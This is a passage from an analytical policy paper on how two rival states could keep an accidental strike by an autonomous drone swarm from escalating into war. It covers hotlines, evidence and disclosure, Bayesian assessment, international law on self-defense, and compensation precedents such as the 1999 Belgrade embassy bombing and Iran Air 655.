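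A system with many members would help if a swarm crossed several countries, or if A and B needed to ask a third government whether its forces were involved. Karson and Koh prefer two members, because each additional member makes coordination harder and brings competing political aims. CATALINK is still a proposal, and a resilient network would not have made Wei take Austin's call. For a swarm accident between two rivals, CATALINK makes most sense as a backup to a line that their officers already use every day.

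### Who answers and what they may say

A duty officer, not a minister, should be awake at a desk to answer at all hours. The officer must be able to reach both the swarm's operators and the air-defense command within a minute. Finding the right office may take negotiation. AsiaOne reports that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, whereas Washington divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Each government should give the other a single point of contact and coordinate its own ministries internally.

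The duty officer also needs authority to say a few things without clearance. On A's side these could be:

- "We have received your message."
- "These drones are ours," or "We do not yet know whose they are."
- "We have lost control of them."
- "We have ordered them to return."
- "You may shoot them down."

The last of these could matter most when the radio link has failed. If A has agreed in writing that B may destroy an armed drone that A cannot recall, A's forces have less reason to treat B's fire as an attack. A would lose some drones and perhaps some secrets in the wreckage, which is a small loss if the alternative is a strike on B's radar station.

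A's leaders may dislike letting a junior officer admit fault. The agreement could therefore provide that a first alert is not an admission of legal responsibility. Statements about motive, compensation and future policy would still need approval from the capital.

Preauthorization also partly addresses the problem Freeman and McFarland describe. A Chinese officer who sends a sentence that the top leaders approved a year earlier is following orders rather than improvising with foreign officials. But no one has shown that the leadership would approve such sentences, or leave the permission in force once a crisis began.

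### Templates, translation, codes and backup links

A first alert should have the same few fields every time: the drones' position and heading, how many there are, whose they are, whether anyone controls them, and what the sender has already done. If each possible answer has a number, both governments can agree on the translations before any incident, and only additional remarks would need a translator. For example, "Control: 2" could mean "we have lost control" in both English and Chinese.

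One wrong digit in a numeric code could change "lost control" to "under control." The receiver's system should therefore send the whole message back in words, and the sender should confirm it. This takes a few seconds if the software does it automatically.

Each side needs people on every shift who can read the other's language, to handle messages that don't fit the template. The American risk reduction center worked in English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian in 2020, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. To add a Chinese line to that center, the United States would have had to hire or train staff.

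The receiver must also know that the message is genuine. In November 2008, after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller who claimed to be India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. India said the minister had made no such call. Software can now imitate a voice, which is another reason to prefer coded text. Each message could carry a digital signature, a code that only the sender's key can produce and the receiver can check. An outsider who stole the key could still send false messages, so B should also check every alert against its own sensor data.

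A single failure must not be able to disable both the main link and its backups. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow depended on a cable across northern Europe, and a Finnish farmer once cut it with a plow. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits. Two links that share a power supply or a building can fail together, just as drones that share software can. Cyber defenses must also leave the incident channel running when they disconnect other military networks.

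### A time budget for a swarm 50 kilometers away

Suppose A's forty drones are 50 kilometers from B's radar station and flying toward it at 150 kilometers an hour. They will arrive in 20 minutes. Suppose also that B notices the drones first and that each step begins only when the previous one has finished. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Minutes | Running total | What to authorize beforehand |
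|---|---|---|---|
| B detects and classifies the drones | 3 | 3 | Nothing, since only better sensors would help |
| B checks internally whether they belong to its own forces | 6 | 9 | B's duty officer may alert A before the checks finish |
| B reaches A's duty officer | 4 | 13 | Contact without an appointment or a minister's approval |
| The two sides authenticate and translate the message | 3 | 16 | Codes and translated templates |
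| A inquires into what happened | 10 | 26 | A's duty officer may order a recall before learning the cause |

A's answer arrives after 26 minutes, six minutes after the drones do. In 26 minutes, the drones could have flown 65 kilometers. The earlier calculation for a 30-kilometer keep-out zone allowed only ten minutes because it left out the internal checks and A's inquiry.

Better equipment would not be enough. Even if a permanently staffed line and ready-made templates cut the time for contact, authentication and translation from seven minutes to two, the total would still be 21 minutes, one minute too long.

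Allowing B's officer to send the alert as soon as B has classified the drones saves more time, because B can continue its internal checks while A looks for an answer. Together with the faster line, this cuts the total to 15 minutes and leaves five for a recall.

The biggest time saving comes from letting A's officer recall any swarm in the area before finding out why it is there. With the slow line and all of B's checks, the recall order would go out after 16 minutes, when the drones were ten kilometers from the radar. All three changes together would cut that to five minutes, when the drones were still 37.5 kilometers away.

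B could exploit a recall-first rule by sending false alerts to drive away A's patrols, much as a rival could exploit drones that always retreat. A could limit the rule to peacetime and to a strip near the border, and withdraw it if B abused it. In a crisis, A's commanders would probably want to suspend the rule. The agreement should require either side to give notice when it does this, so that B does not wait for a recall that nobody will order.

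The margin also depends on how far away B detects the drones. Radars often miss low-flying aircraft, as Estonia found in 2026. If B's radar first picked up the swarm at 20 kilometers, B would have eight minutes in all. Even with every change in place, A's recall would go out with only three minutes left. If the drones could not receive the recall, B would have to rely on its defenses.

If A notices the problem first, it can warn B without waiting for an inquiry. The same steps then take 16 minutes at the slower pace, or five minutes with the faster line and permission to send an alert before checking further. A's operators should therefore call as soon as they lose control of armed drones near the border, even if they expect to regain it. But if a third party has taken control and A's screens look normal, B will have to make the first call.

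An answer that arrives after the attack can still prevent a war. At minute 26, six minutes after the drones arrive, the radar station may be burning, but B's leaders may not yet have decided whether to retaliate. Whether a late answer helps depends on the limit on automatic return fire, because the explanation comes too late if B's missiles launched at minute 22.

### Regular drills

Drills can replace these invented times with measured ones. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have traditionally sent each other test messages every hour, which shows that the equipment works and someone is at the desk. Karson and Koh likewise want regular nonemergency exchanges on an AI channel. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

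A test message does not show whether an officer will act on a real alert. An unannounced drill would be a better test, perhaps starting at three in the morning on a holiday, with an alert clearly marked as an exercise. The receiving officer would have to acknowledge it, find the commander of an imaginary swarm and send back an approved sentence. Both sides would record how long each step took. They should repeat the drill with the main link switched off and with an officer who is new to the post.

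Drills must be unmistakably marked as drills, since one that looks real could cause the crisis it is meant to prevent. Both governments should also agree not to cancel drills in protest when relations worsen. China might cancel them anyway, as it has cancelled other military contacts. If it did, American planners would learn before an accident that the line might go unanswered, and could require their own drones to turn back at a greater distance.

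## The first hours: telling accident from attack and deciding what to disclose

Before anyone can explain what a swarm did, the victim's leaders may have to decide whether to retaliate, and the leaders of the country that owns the swarm have to decide how much to reveal about their weapons. The nearest precedent between nuclear-armed rivals came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a single missile into Pakistan.

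### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's air force detected it over India at 6:43 p.m. on March 9, according to the military statement reprinted in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). It suddenly turned toward Pakistan and fell near the city of Mian Channu at 6:50. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, says it flew 124 kilometers inside Pakistan at up to three times the speed of sound. It damaged civilian property but killed nobody.

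The two governments then dealt with each other mostly in public.

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | India told Pakistan nothing, as far as the official record shows | None |
| March 10 | Pakistan's military announced the intrusion and asked India to explain it | Press briefing |
| March 11 | India admitted the "accidental firing of a missile" and called it "deeply regrettable" | Written press statement |
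| March 12 | Pakistan asked seven questions and demanded a joint investigation | Public statement and a meeting with India's chargé d'affaires |
| March 15 | India's defense minister promised to fix any shortcoming that an inquiry found | Speech to parliament |
| August 23 | India's air force blamed three officers, whom the government dismissed | Public notice |

Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Indian air force officials moved to shut down their missile systems to prevent more launches. They did not use the hotline between the two armies, which India and Pakistan later used to agree to stop fighting in May 2025. India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that India had learned only later where the missile landed, according to Rediff (2022). India could still have warned Pakistan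 that a missile was loose. A 1991 agreement requires both countries to report accidental airspace violations promptly, according to a second article from CASS. Anonymous sources told an Indian news site that India had informed Pakistan privately, but no official Indian statement mentioned this.

Bloomberg's sources say that Pakistan prepared to launch a similar missile in response but held back because an initial assessment indicated "something was amiss." Neither government confirmed this account, and the sources did not explain what had looked wrong.

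The public record suggests some reasons for Pakistan's restraint. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) points out that a ceasefire was holding and that Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. At the March 10 briefing, Pakistan's military spokesman called the missile "certainly unarmed" and did not say India had fired it deliberately. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) adds that it hit no military target. Pakistani officers could establish most of this themselves within a day, while India was still silent, so India's explanation cannot have caused Pakistan's restraint on the first evening.

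A lawyer for the Indian government later told a court that the misfire could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). The lawyer was defending the dismissal of one of the officers and so had a reason to stress the danger.

India's account also changed. In March 2022 the defense ministry blamed a technical malfunction. In August, Janes reported, the air force blamed officers who had departed from procedure. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024) describes a court filing that gave a more specific cause, which was that someone had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box. All three accounts could be true, but they came out over two years. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure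 of the incident* (2022) that India had evaded its questions and ignored its demand for a joint inquiry. A later Pakistani study by Kazmi still rules out an accident. Officers who believe that India lied in 2022 will find it harder to believe an honest explanation next time.

### Who should do what, and by when

A swarm's owner should first ground any weapons that might share the fault, as India's air force reportedly did. The timetable below adds the calls and updates that India did not make. A again owns the drones. The times are illustrative and are measured from when the first drone hits B.

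| Deadline | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The operators recall the remaining drones and lock their weapons | The air-defense commander keeps firing at the drones but blocks automatic strikes on A |
| 5 minutes | The duty officer tells B that A has lost control and that B may shoot the drones down | The duty officer tells A where the drones are and asks whether A controls them |
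| 15 minutes | The senior commander grounds other drones with the same software and stops automatic return fire | The head of government sets a time before which nobody may retaliate for this strike |
| 1 hour | The swarm's unit copies its logs and keeps the operators apart until investigators arrive | Radar crews save their recordings, and engineers seal off the wreckage |
| 2 hours | The defense minister tells B privately what A knows and does not know | The defense minister tells A which evidence would help most |
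| 3 hours | The government publicly admits that the drones are its own and promises an investigation | The government publishes the damage and casualties without assigning a motive |
| Every 6 hours after that | The duty officer sends an update, even if there is nothing new | The duty officer replies with findings from the wreckage |

Both sides have to pause their automatic responses, because A's defenses may detect B's interceptor missiles near the border and classify them as an attack. B's pause applies only to retaliation for the strike that has already happened. If a second wave arrives or A's bombers take off, B's leaders can reconsider at once.

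They should also weigh the risk of pausing. The risk is small if B's forces can survive another strike, but much greater if the swarm has destroyed the radar that protects them. Telling A about the deadline would give an honest government a reason to produce evidence quickly, but an attacker would also learn how long it had before B might strike back.

Evidence can disappear quickly. Restarting a control station may erase its memory, and some recording systems overwrite old data. B's engineers have to make unexploded warheads safe, but they should photograph each drone first and film themselves opening it, so that A cannot easily accuse them of planting parts. A's investigators should question the operators separately, before they can agree on a story.

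In its first call, A should stick to technical facts, as Karson and Koh recommend for an AI incident channel. Hearing "we have ordered a recall" is useful to B in the first hour, but a theory about hackers is not. If A later finds that an early message was wrong, it should say which part and why. Otherwise B may notice that A's account has changed and treat the change as a lie.

### Signs of an accident and how to fake them

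B's analysts can look at what the swarm hit, what A's other forces were doing, what A's operators transmitted, what the wreckage contains and whether A tried to stop the drones. If A wanted to disguise an attack as an accident, it could fake some of these signs much more easily than others.

**Target choice.** A swarm that falls in a forest has probably gone astray, while one that destroys a radar station looks deliberate. An attacker who wants to destroy the radar can't pass the attack off as an accident by hitting a forest instead, but one who only wants to test B's defenses can. CISS's *The Indian Missile Launch in Pakistan*, from another Pakistani think tank, argues that Indian personnel may have fired an unarmed missile at a harmless site to test Pakistan's defenses or provoke it into mobilizing, but it has no direct evidence for this. A valuable target doesn't prove an attack either,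 because a lost drone's software may select it by mistake, as a Latvian officer suspected in Rezekne.

**Force movements.** A government that expects retaliation will usually disperse its aircraft, send ships to sea or move its leaders to shelters. These steps are hard to hide completely, but their absence doesn't prove the strike was an accident, because an attacker could skip them and a surprise attack by forty drones needs little preparation. B should rely on what it recorded before the strike, because A may put its forces on alert afterward for fear of retaliation even if the strike was an accident.

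Radio traffic may suggest an accident if B hears A's operators repeatedly calling the drones or detects a burst of messages between the unit and its headquarters. Encryption would hide the content of the messages but not their timing. However, A can easily fake this traffic. Silence is ambiguous too, because a swarm that needs no instructions after launch will be quiet whether or not A intended the attack.

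**Wreckage.** Investigators can check the wreckage for the loaded route, the state of the warheads and whether several drones carry the same corrupted map. An attacker could load a corrupted map before launch to make the attack look like an accident, but the false data would also have to match the path that B's radar recorded. Bloomberg's sources said the Indian missile did not arm itself because it never reached its intended destination, which does not mean that it could not have exploded. Examining wreckage also takes time, and after months of work in the Baltic states, the cause of some incursions was still disputed.

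A's attempts to stop the swarm can help B judge whether the attack was an accident. B can see on radar whether the drones turn back. A can also send its own fighters after them, or tell B how to jam them. If A were faking an accident, it could recall ten drones and let thirty continue, or send the order when the target was already burning. B should therefore check how many drones turned back and whether they did so in time to spare the target, because A would have to give up the attack to stage a complete recall.

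### Working out the odds

In this example, which uses invented numbers, B's analysts combine the signs using Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability. They start with prior odds, their estimate of the odds of an accident before they look at the evidence. For each sign, they multiply the odds by how many times more often they would expect to see it after an accident than after an attack.

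Suppose B thinks a strike in calm times is four times as likely to be an accident as an attack. B sees that A's forces have not moved. If that would be true in 95 percent of accidents but only 19 percent of attacks, the odds of an accident rise by a factor of 5, from 4 to 1 to 20 to 1. But the swarm has hit a valuable radar station, which attackers would choose ten times as often as an accidental strike would hit one. That multiplies the odds by 0.1, bringing them down to 2 to 1, or a 67 percent probability of an accident.

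A may then claim, without evidence, that it was an accident. An innocent government might say this 90 percent of the time and an attacker 75 percent, so the claim multiplies the odds of an accident by only 1.2. If B instead watches A recall the drones, the factor might be 10, because perhaps 60 percent of innocent governments would manage a recall and only 6 percent of attackers would stage one.

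| Step | Odds multiplied by | Chance of accident in calm times | Chance of accident in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 80% | 20% |
| A's forces have not moved | 5 | 95% | 56% |
| The swarm hit a valuable target | 0.1 | 67% | 11% |
| A claims an accident without evidence | 1.2 | 71% | 13% |
| B watches a recall (instead of the claim) | 10 | 95% | 56% |

The crisis column starts from odds of 1 to 4 that the strike was an accident. A's claim alone barely raises the odds in either column. The recall raises them far more, but in a crisis B's leaders would still see little more than an even chance of an accident. To bring them to the same 95 percent, A would need further evidence that multiplies the odds by 16, such as the same corrupted map in several drones and an inspection of the control station. Investigators could hardly gather that within hours.

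A can provide this strong evidence only while some of the drones are still flying, because it can't recall drones that have hit or crashed. The absence of a recall also counts against A. With the same invented percentages, if B watched for a recall and saw none, it would lower its calm estimate from 67 to 46 percent. That would be unfair if A's radio link had failed, which is one reason for A to report such a failure at once.

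A's commanders can also weaken its case by moving their forces before B has a clear picture of them. B could then no longer use the first sign, and the calm estimate would fall from 67 percent to 29. Keeping forces still is hard for a commander who expects retaliation, so A's top leadership should order it within the first 15 minutes.

This method would correctly identify the 2022 missile as a likely accident. If the harmless landing site multiplied the odds of an accident by 3, the estimate for a calm period would reach 98 percent before India said anything.

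Multiplying the factors assumes that the signs are independent, which they would not be if the attacker were careful. A government that kept its forces still to avoid suspicion might also stage a recall. If that possibility cut the recall's factor from 10 to 2, the final figures would be 80 percent in calm times and 20 percent in a crisis.

The decision to retaliate depends on the risk of waiting as well as the probability of an accident. At 13 percent, retaliating at once would mean about one chance in eight of starting a war over an accident, so B's leaders might still wait if waiting was safe. B's ministries should settle their rough factors in writing beforehand, because frightened officials may otherwise choose numbers that support what they already want to do.

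### Why good evidence is costly to share

Recalling the drones is more credible than claiming an accident because it is what political scientists call a costly signal. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a signal is credible when sending it would hurt a dishonest sender, even if it wouldn't hurt an honest one. A government that intended the attack could still say "it was an accident," but it would have to give up the attack to turn all the drones around.

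Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes signals by when the sender pays. Each kind has a counterpart after a swarm accident:

- A government ties its hands when it makes a promise expensive to break. A could publicly promise to keep armed drones 100 kilometers from B for a month.
- It sinks costs when it pays at once and cannot get the money back, for example by ditching its own drones in the sea.
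- It pays in installments when the cost continues, as it would if A grounded its swarms for months.
- It accepts a reducible cost when it pays now but can recover the expense through later behavior. A could buy a better recall system, which would pay for itself only if A really wanted its drones back.

Of these four examples, only ditching the drones can help in the first minutes. The promise could follow within hours, and the other two would mainly persuade B not to retaliate later.

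*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four kinds of signal to the harder problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It warns that a government's intentions can change, and that the gains from breaking a promise may outweigh any penalty. Both problems are less severe after a swarm accident, because A mainly has to convince B about one past event and the next few hours.

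Yoder finds that the usual ways of reassuring a rival harm honest governments as well as dishonest ones, often by making them more vulnerable. Honest governments then hold back, which makes it easier for dishonest ones to look like them. In a swarm accident, the evidence that would best prove A's good faith could also help B defeat A's swarms.

Arms control has faced this problem for decades. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that agreements are rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* adds that the information used to check an agreement can also expose other capabilities or targets.

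Pakistan's questions in 2022 show how closely telling accident from attack is connected to deciding what to disclose. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pakistan asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and whether India kept missiles primed for launch during maintenance. Honest answers might have supported India's account, but they would also have shown Pakistan's planners how quickly India could fire in a war. India chose to protect its secrets. Its first statement ran to 75 words, and the defense minister's speech did not name the missile, the launch site or the service responsible, as the Indian news site The Wire reported.

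A swarm's owner could disclose more than that while still withholding the most sensitive details.

| Evidence | What it could show about the accident | What else B could learn | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall order | A tried to stop the drones | A signal that B could record and imitate | Use a code that works only once, and let B watch the drones turn |
| Flight log | When the drones' calculated position went wrong | Which kinds of jamming or false signals work | Release times and positions only |
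| Messages between drones | How the swarm chose its target | The swarm's tactics and weak points | Let agreed experts read extracts without taking copies |
| Target list | Whether A had loaded the radar station as a target for this flight | What A plans to hit in a war | Have an outside expert answer that one question |

The target list is the most awkward item to disclose. If the drones attacked the radar station because it was on a list for wartime use, the list could prove that the attack was a mistake, but also that A had planned to attack the station in a war. A's leaders should decide before any accident whether they would admit this. They could also avoid the problem by removing wartime target lists from drones on peacetime flights.

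Before A decides what to release, it can protect its credibility by sending B a digital fingerprint of the complete logs within the first hour. This is a short code that software calculates from the files and that would change if anyone altered them. B could not learn the logs' contents from the code. If A later showed the logs to B or to outside experts, they could recalculate the code and confirm that A had not edited the files since the first hour. A match would not prove that the logs were genuine when A sent the code, so B should also compare them with radar recordings that A has not seen.

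### Private, public or third-party disclosure

The best evidence on private and public messages comes from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used statistical learning to analyze more than 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis and measure how Soviet behavior affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve, meaning willingness to fight. Actions influenced that view more than words did, and private statements influenced it more than public ones, which were noisier.

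This supports putting the recall first, then the private call, then the press statement. The support is indirect because the study covers one crisis and how one government judged its rival's resolve. That government might have responded differently to a rival trying to prove its innocence.

A private message also lets A reach B in minutes, include technical details and admit a fault without humiliating itself in public. But B's leaders may face crowds demanding revenge and have nothing to show them. A could also deny in public what it told B in private.

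A public admission addresses both problems, and in theory it also holds A to its word, because a government that lied would lose face. That penalty may be small in practice. Yoder cites experiments in which domestic audiences punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. An admission that turns out to be wrong also does lasting damage, so A's statement in the third hour should cover only whose drones they were, what A has done to stop them and when it will say more.

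An outside investigator could examine sensitive logs and report the conclusion without giving the files to B, but this helps only if B trusts the investigator. In March 2022 the US State Department said it had no indication that the Indian launch was anything but an accident, but this did not satisfy Pakistan. The CASS article on Indian misinformation complained that the world had accepted India's account and would have treated Pakistan differently.

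A joint investigation, such as the one Pakistan requested, would give the victim more confidence, but it would give a rival's officers direct access to the weapon's secrets. A and B could instead agree beforehand on a few experts from countries that both accept, and on which files those experts may read. The experts would probably need a day or more to travel and begin work. They could help prevent a delayed reprisal or settle a dispute over compensation, but they would arrive too late to help B's leaders on the first night.

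*Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends rehearsing costly signals in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors, because they can confuse some audiences. For a swarm accident, the rehearsal should include A's order to keep its other forces still. B's analysts could then tell A's officers which movements would have looked like preparations to attack.

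## Agreeing in advance on a proportionate response

Two rivals can agree in advance how the victim of an accident may respond, what the owner must pay, and what evidence would justify using force. International law gives them a starting point, but lawyers disagree about whether an accident can count as an attack.

### When the victim may strike back

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 allows self-defense if an "armed attack" occurs. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, so a swarm's use of force could be illegal without giving the victim a right to strike back.

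The court applied this test to American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag, and injured six crew members. The United States blamed Iran and attacked the first platforms three days later. The ICJ (2003) ruled that a state claiming self-defense must prove that it suffered an armed attack, and found that the United States had not proved Iran fired the missile. American investigators had no fragments of it, their satellite pictures were unclear, and their eyewitness testified ten years later. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), this and the other incidents the United States cited did not seem to be an armed attack, even taken together. The court left open whether the mining of a single warship could count as an armed attack.

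No government can meet a court's standard of proof in the first hour of a crisis, but B's leaders can learn from the ruling what they might have to prove later if they strike back at once.

The United States sets a lower threshold than the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because it treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* applies both standards to the damage at the Latvian oil depot and the Estonian power plant in 2026. Both strikes would meet the American standard but not the ICJ's. Rivals that follow different standards could therefore each believe that the law supports their position.

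Even after an armed attack, force in self-defense must be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if B cannot otherwise stop the attack or prevent another, and the ICJ holds that B is not the sole judge of this. Lawyers usually measure proportionality by what B needs to do to protect itself, not by the number of dead on each side. If A's drones have all crashed and no more are coming, a strike on their launch site would be punishment, which self-defense does not cover.

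B may still shoot at the drones themselves. Just Security bases this on every state's right to keep intruders out and to protect people and property on its territory.

### Whether an honest mistake counts

Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) that a state can break the ban on force without meaning to use force. Most specialists believe that intent is required. Buchan rejects three versions of this requirement, under which state A must have meant to hit the particular target (specific intent), to attack state B (hostile intent), or to use force against somebody (general intent). Buchan would ask instead whether a reasonable state in A's position would have foreseen the harm. The table shows when each test would make A responsible for using force against B.

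| What happened | Specific intent | Hostile intent | General intent | Buchan's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks one building in B and hits another | No | Yes | Yes | If foreseeable |
| A attacks a third country and hits B | No | No | Yes | If foreseeable |
| A fault launches A's weapon at B | No | No | No | If foreseeable |

Under Buchan's test, taking precautions does not excuse A if the harm was still foreseeable. For example, A is responsible if it flies a drone into a storm that forecasters had predicted and the drone crashes in B, but not if the storm was a freak event. A government that sends out a swarm without testing it properly would be responsible for almost anything the swarm did.

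Buchan argues that requiring intent leaves a loophole, because victims can rarely prove what a government intended. Some victims have treated intent as irrelevant. After American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China told the Security Council that the attack broke international law "whether deliberate or not." Iran argued in 1990 that the American destruction of an Iranian airliner would have been just as unlawful even if the plane had been misidentified.

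Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* finds the law unclear but leans the other way. The Charter bans force "against" another state, which suggests the force must be aimed at that state. On May 29, 2026, a drone that Romania identified as Russian hit an apartment building in the town of Galați and injured two people. When the article appeared soon afterward, no state had accused Russia of breaking the ban. The article acknowledges that governments may have kept quiet to avoid escalation, so their silence is weak evidence of how they interpret the law.

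Its practical objection to a foreseeability test is stronger. Russia knows that Ukrainian defenses can push its drones toward Romania, so under this test every launch near Romania might count as a use of force against it. Ukraine would face the same charge over drones that stray into the Baltic states. Erin Pobjie, another specialist, takes a middle position: a state must have intended the action, but perhaps not its effect.

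The more important question for two governments trying to avoid a war is whether an unintended strike can be an armed attack. Lawfare has published an argument that it cannot, though the victim may still claim compensation. Buchan's test would be most dangerous if combined with the American threshold, because the victim would then have a right to strike back after almost any foreseeable accident that did serious damage. The rivals could rule this out by agreeing that a state owes compensation for an unintended strike, but that the strike does not by itself give the victim a right to retaliate. Neither would have to give up its legal theory or its right of self-defense against a deliberate attack.

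A would owe that debt under either theory. Sending armed drones into another country's airspace violates its sovereignty, even if unintended. A must stop the violation and make full reparation for the damage. It cannot plead that events were beyond its control if its own conduct contributed to them. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) explains that an honest mistake may protect an officer from criminal charges without excusing the state. It cites a 1904 case in which Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international inquiry found no justification for the firing, and Russia paid compensation.

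### When a third party diverts the swarm

If an outsider hijacks A's swarm and turns it against B, both A and the outsider may be responsible. Buchan first asks whether the damage would have happened without each one's actions. B's ship would have been safe if A had not launched the drones or if the outsider had not hijacked them, so both caused the damage.

The next test is what each side should have foreseen. A is responsible if it should have known that its drones were vulnerable, perhaps because jamming had brought down a similar one before, but not if it tested them thoroughly and the hijacker used an unprecedented method. A state that steers a swarm into a ship can foresee the result. But a state that jams a drone's radio, reasonably expecting only to cut it off from its operator, may escape responsibility if the drone crashes.

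By this reasoning, responsibility grows with each incident. Just Security argues that after the Baltic crashes of March 2026, Russian jamming crews must have known by May that drones might stray into neighboring countries. Buchan's test would lead to the same conclusion about Ukraine, whose planners also knew that their drones were straying.

When several states are responsible, B can claim against any of them but cannot recover more in total than it lost. If the hijackers were a private group, A might be the only state B could claim against. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on force binds such groups.

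Investigators might need months to decide what A should have foreseen. The rivals could therefore agree that the owner of the drones pays the victims first and recovers the money from the hijacker later. This gives A a reason to secure its drones, and the families do not have to wait until the hijacker is identified. A might object that an enemy could then cost it money by hacking its drones, so the agreement could cap the first payment and state that paying is not an admission of fault.

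The duty to pay should not give B a right to attack A. B also should not attack the suspected hijacker on early evidence, which may be planted.

### Six steps and the evidence for each

The agreed response could have six steps. B should have the evidence in the last column before each one.

| Step | What happens | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down the attackers | B destroys drones that are attacking or about to attack | Sensor data on what the drones are doing, with no finding about motive |
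| Demand an explanation | B asks A whose drones they are and whether A controls them | A radar track, radio signal or piece of wreckage that points to A |
| Suspend similar operations | A grounds all drones with the same software, and B keeps its own swarms away from A's forces | A's admission, or two independent signs that the drones were A's |
| Investigate jointly | Experts whom both sides accept examine logs and wreckage | Signs that the attack has stopped and A has grounded its drones |
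| Compensate | A pays a fixed sum quickly and the rest later | A finding that A's drones did the damage, whatever the motive |
| Retaliate in kind | B attacks the forces involved, on a limited scale | Evidence that A's government ordered the attack and that only force can prevent another |

The last step is lawful only as self-defense. "In kind" should therefore limit the type and scale of B's response, without entitling B to inflict equal losses. If another wave arrives, B can defend itself without first completing the earlier steps.

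A might refuse to explain the attack, to ground its drones or to pay compensation. Refusal alone does not prove that A ordered the attack, because A may be protecting military secrets, as India did after its missile landed in Pakistan. B can respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break a legal obligation but are allowed as a way to make a wrongdoer stop and pay compensation. Countermeasures cannot involve force, but B could, for example, close its airports to A's airlines despite a treaty that gives them access.

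B should keep talking to A throughout. It can suspend swarm patrols, trade talks or state visits, but it should keep military contacts open because both sides need them to prevent another accident.

### What the United States paid for Belgrade and Iran Air

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring 27. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office and had used an outdated map. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for the US Congress, describes what followed.

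The United States apologized the next day, but the Chinese government did not publicize any American apology until May 11. By then, tens of thousands of people had protested in China outside buildings belonging to the United States and other NATO countries. President Jiang Zemin did not speak with President Bill Clinton until May 14, a week after the bombing. China demanded an apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results and severe punishment of those responsible. It also suspended high-level military contacts and two other dialogues.

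The two governments agreed on July 30 that the United States would pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and it paid on August 25. In December they agreed that the United States would pay $28 million for the embassy and China would pay $2.87 million for the damage protesters had done to American buildings. They settled compensation without agreeing on the cause, since China never accepted the American explanation. In April 2000, after the CIA had fired one officer and reprimanded six managers, China again demanded punishment. China's response resembled the first five steps of the plan, except that China cut military contacts and there was no joint investigation.

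An American cruiser, the Vincennes, destroyed an Iranian airliner above the Strait of Hormuz on July 3, 1988. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the plane, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking military aircraft. None of the 290 people on it survived. President Ronald Reagan expressed regret that day but called the shooting a proper defensive action. Eight days later, a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) offered money to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. It also put a "particularly heavy burden of responsibility" on Iran's government for continuing its war with Iraq.

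Iran sued in May 1989, and the two governments ended the case by agreement in February 1996, according to an order of the ICJ (1996). The ICJ's *Settlement Agreement* set the payment at $131.8 million, which also covered some other claims. Of this, $61.8 million went to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 per victim.

Families in the Belgrade case had an agreement after 12 weeks, while the Iranian families waited more than seven and a half years. In both cases the United States refused to admit legal liability. But it said from the start that the embassy bombing was an error, whereas it defended the Vincennes and blamed Iran. That difference probably helps explain the longer wait, though relations with Iran were also far worse. A swarm's owner can follow the Belgrade example by admitting the mistake and leaving legal liability open.

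### Twelve dead sailors

Suppose A's swarm is patrolling a disputed strait when nine of its drones turn toward a frigate from B. The crew shoots down six, and the other three hit the ship and kill 12 sailors. The rest of the swarm circles 20 kilometers away.

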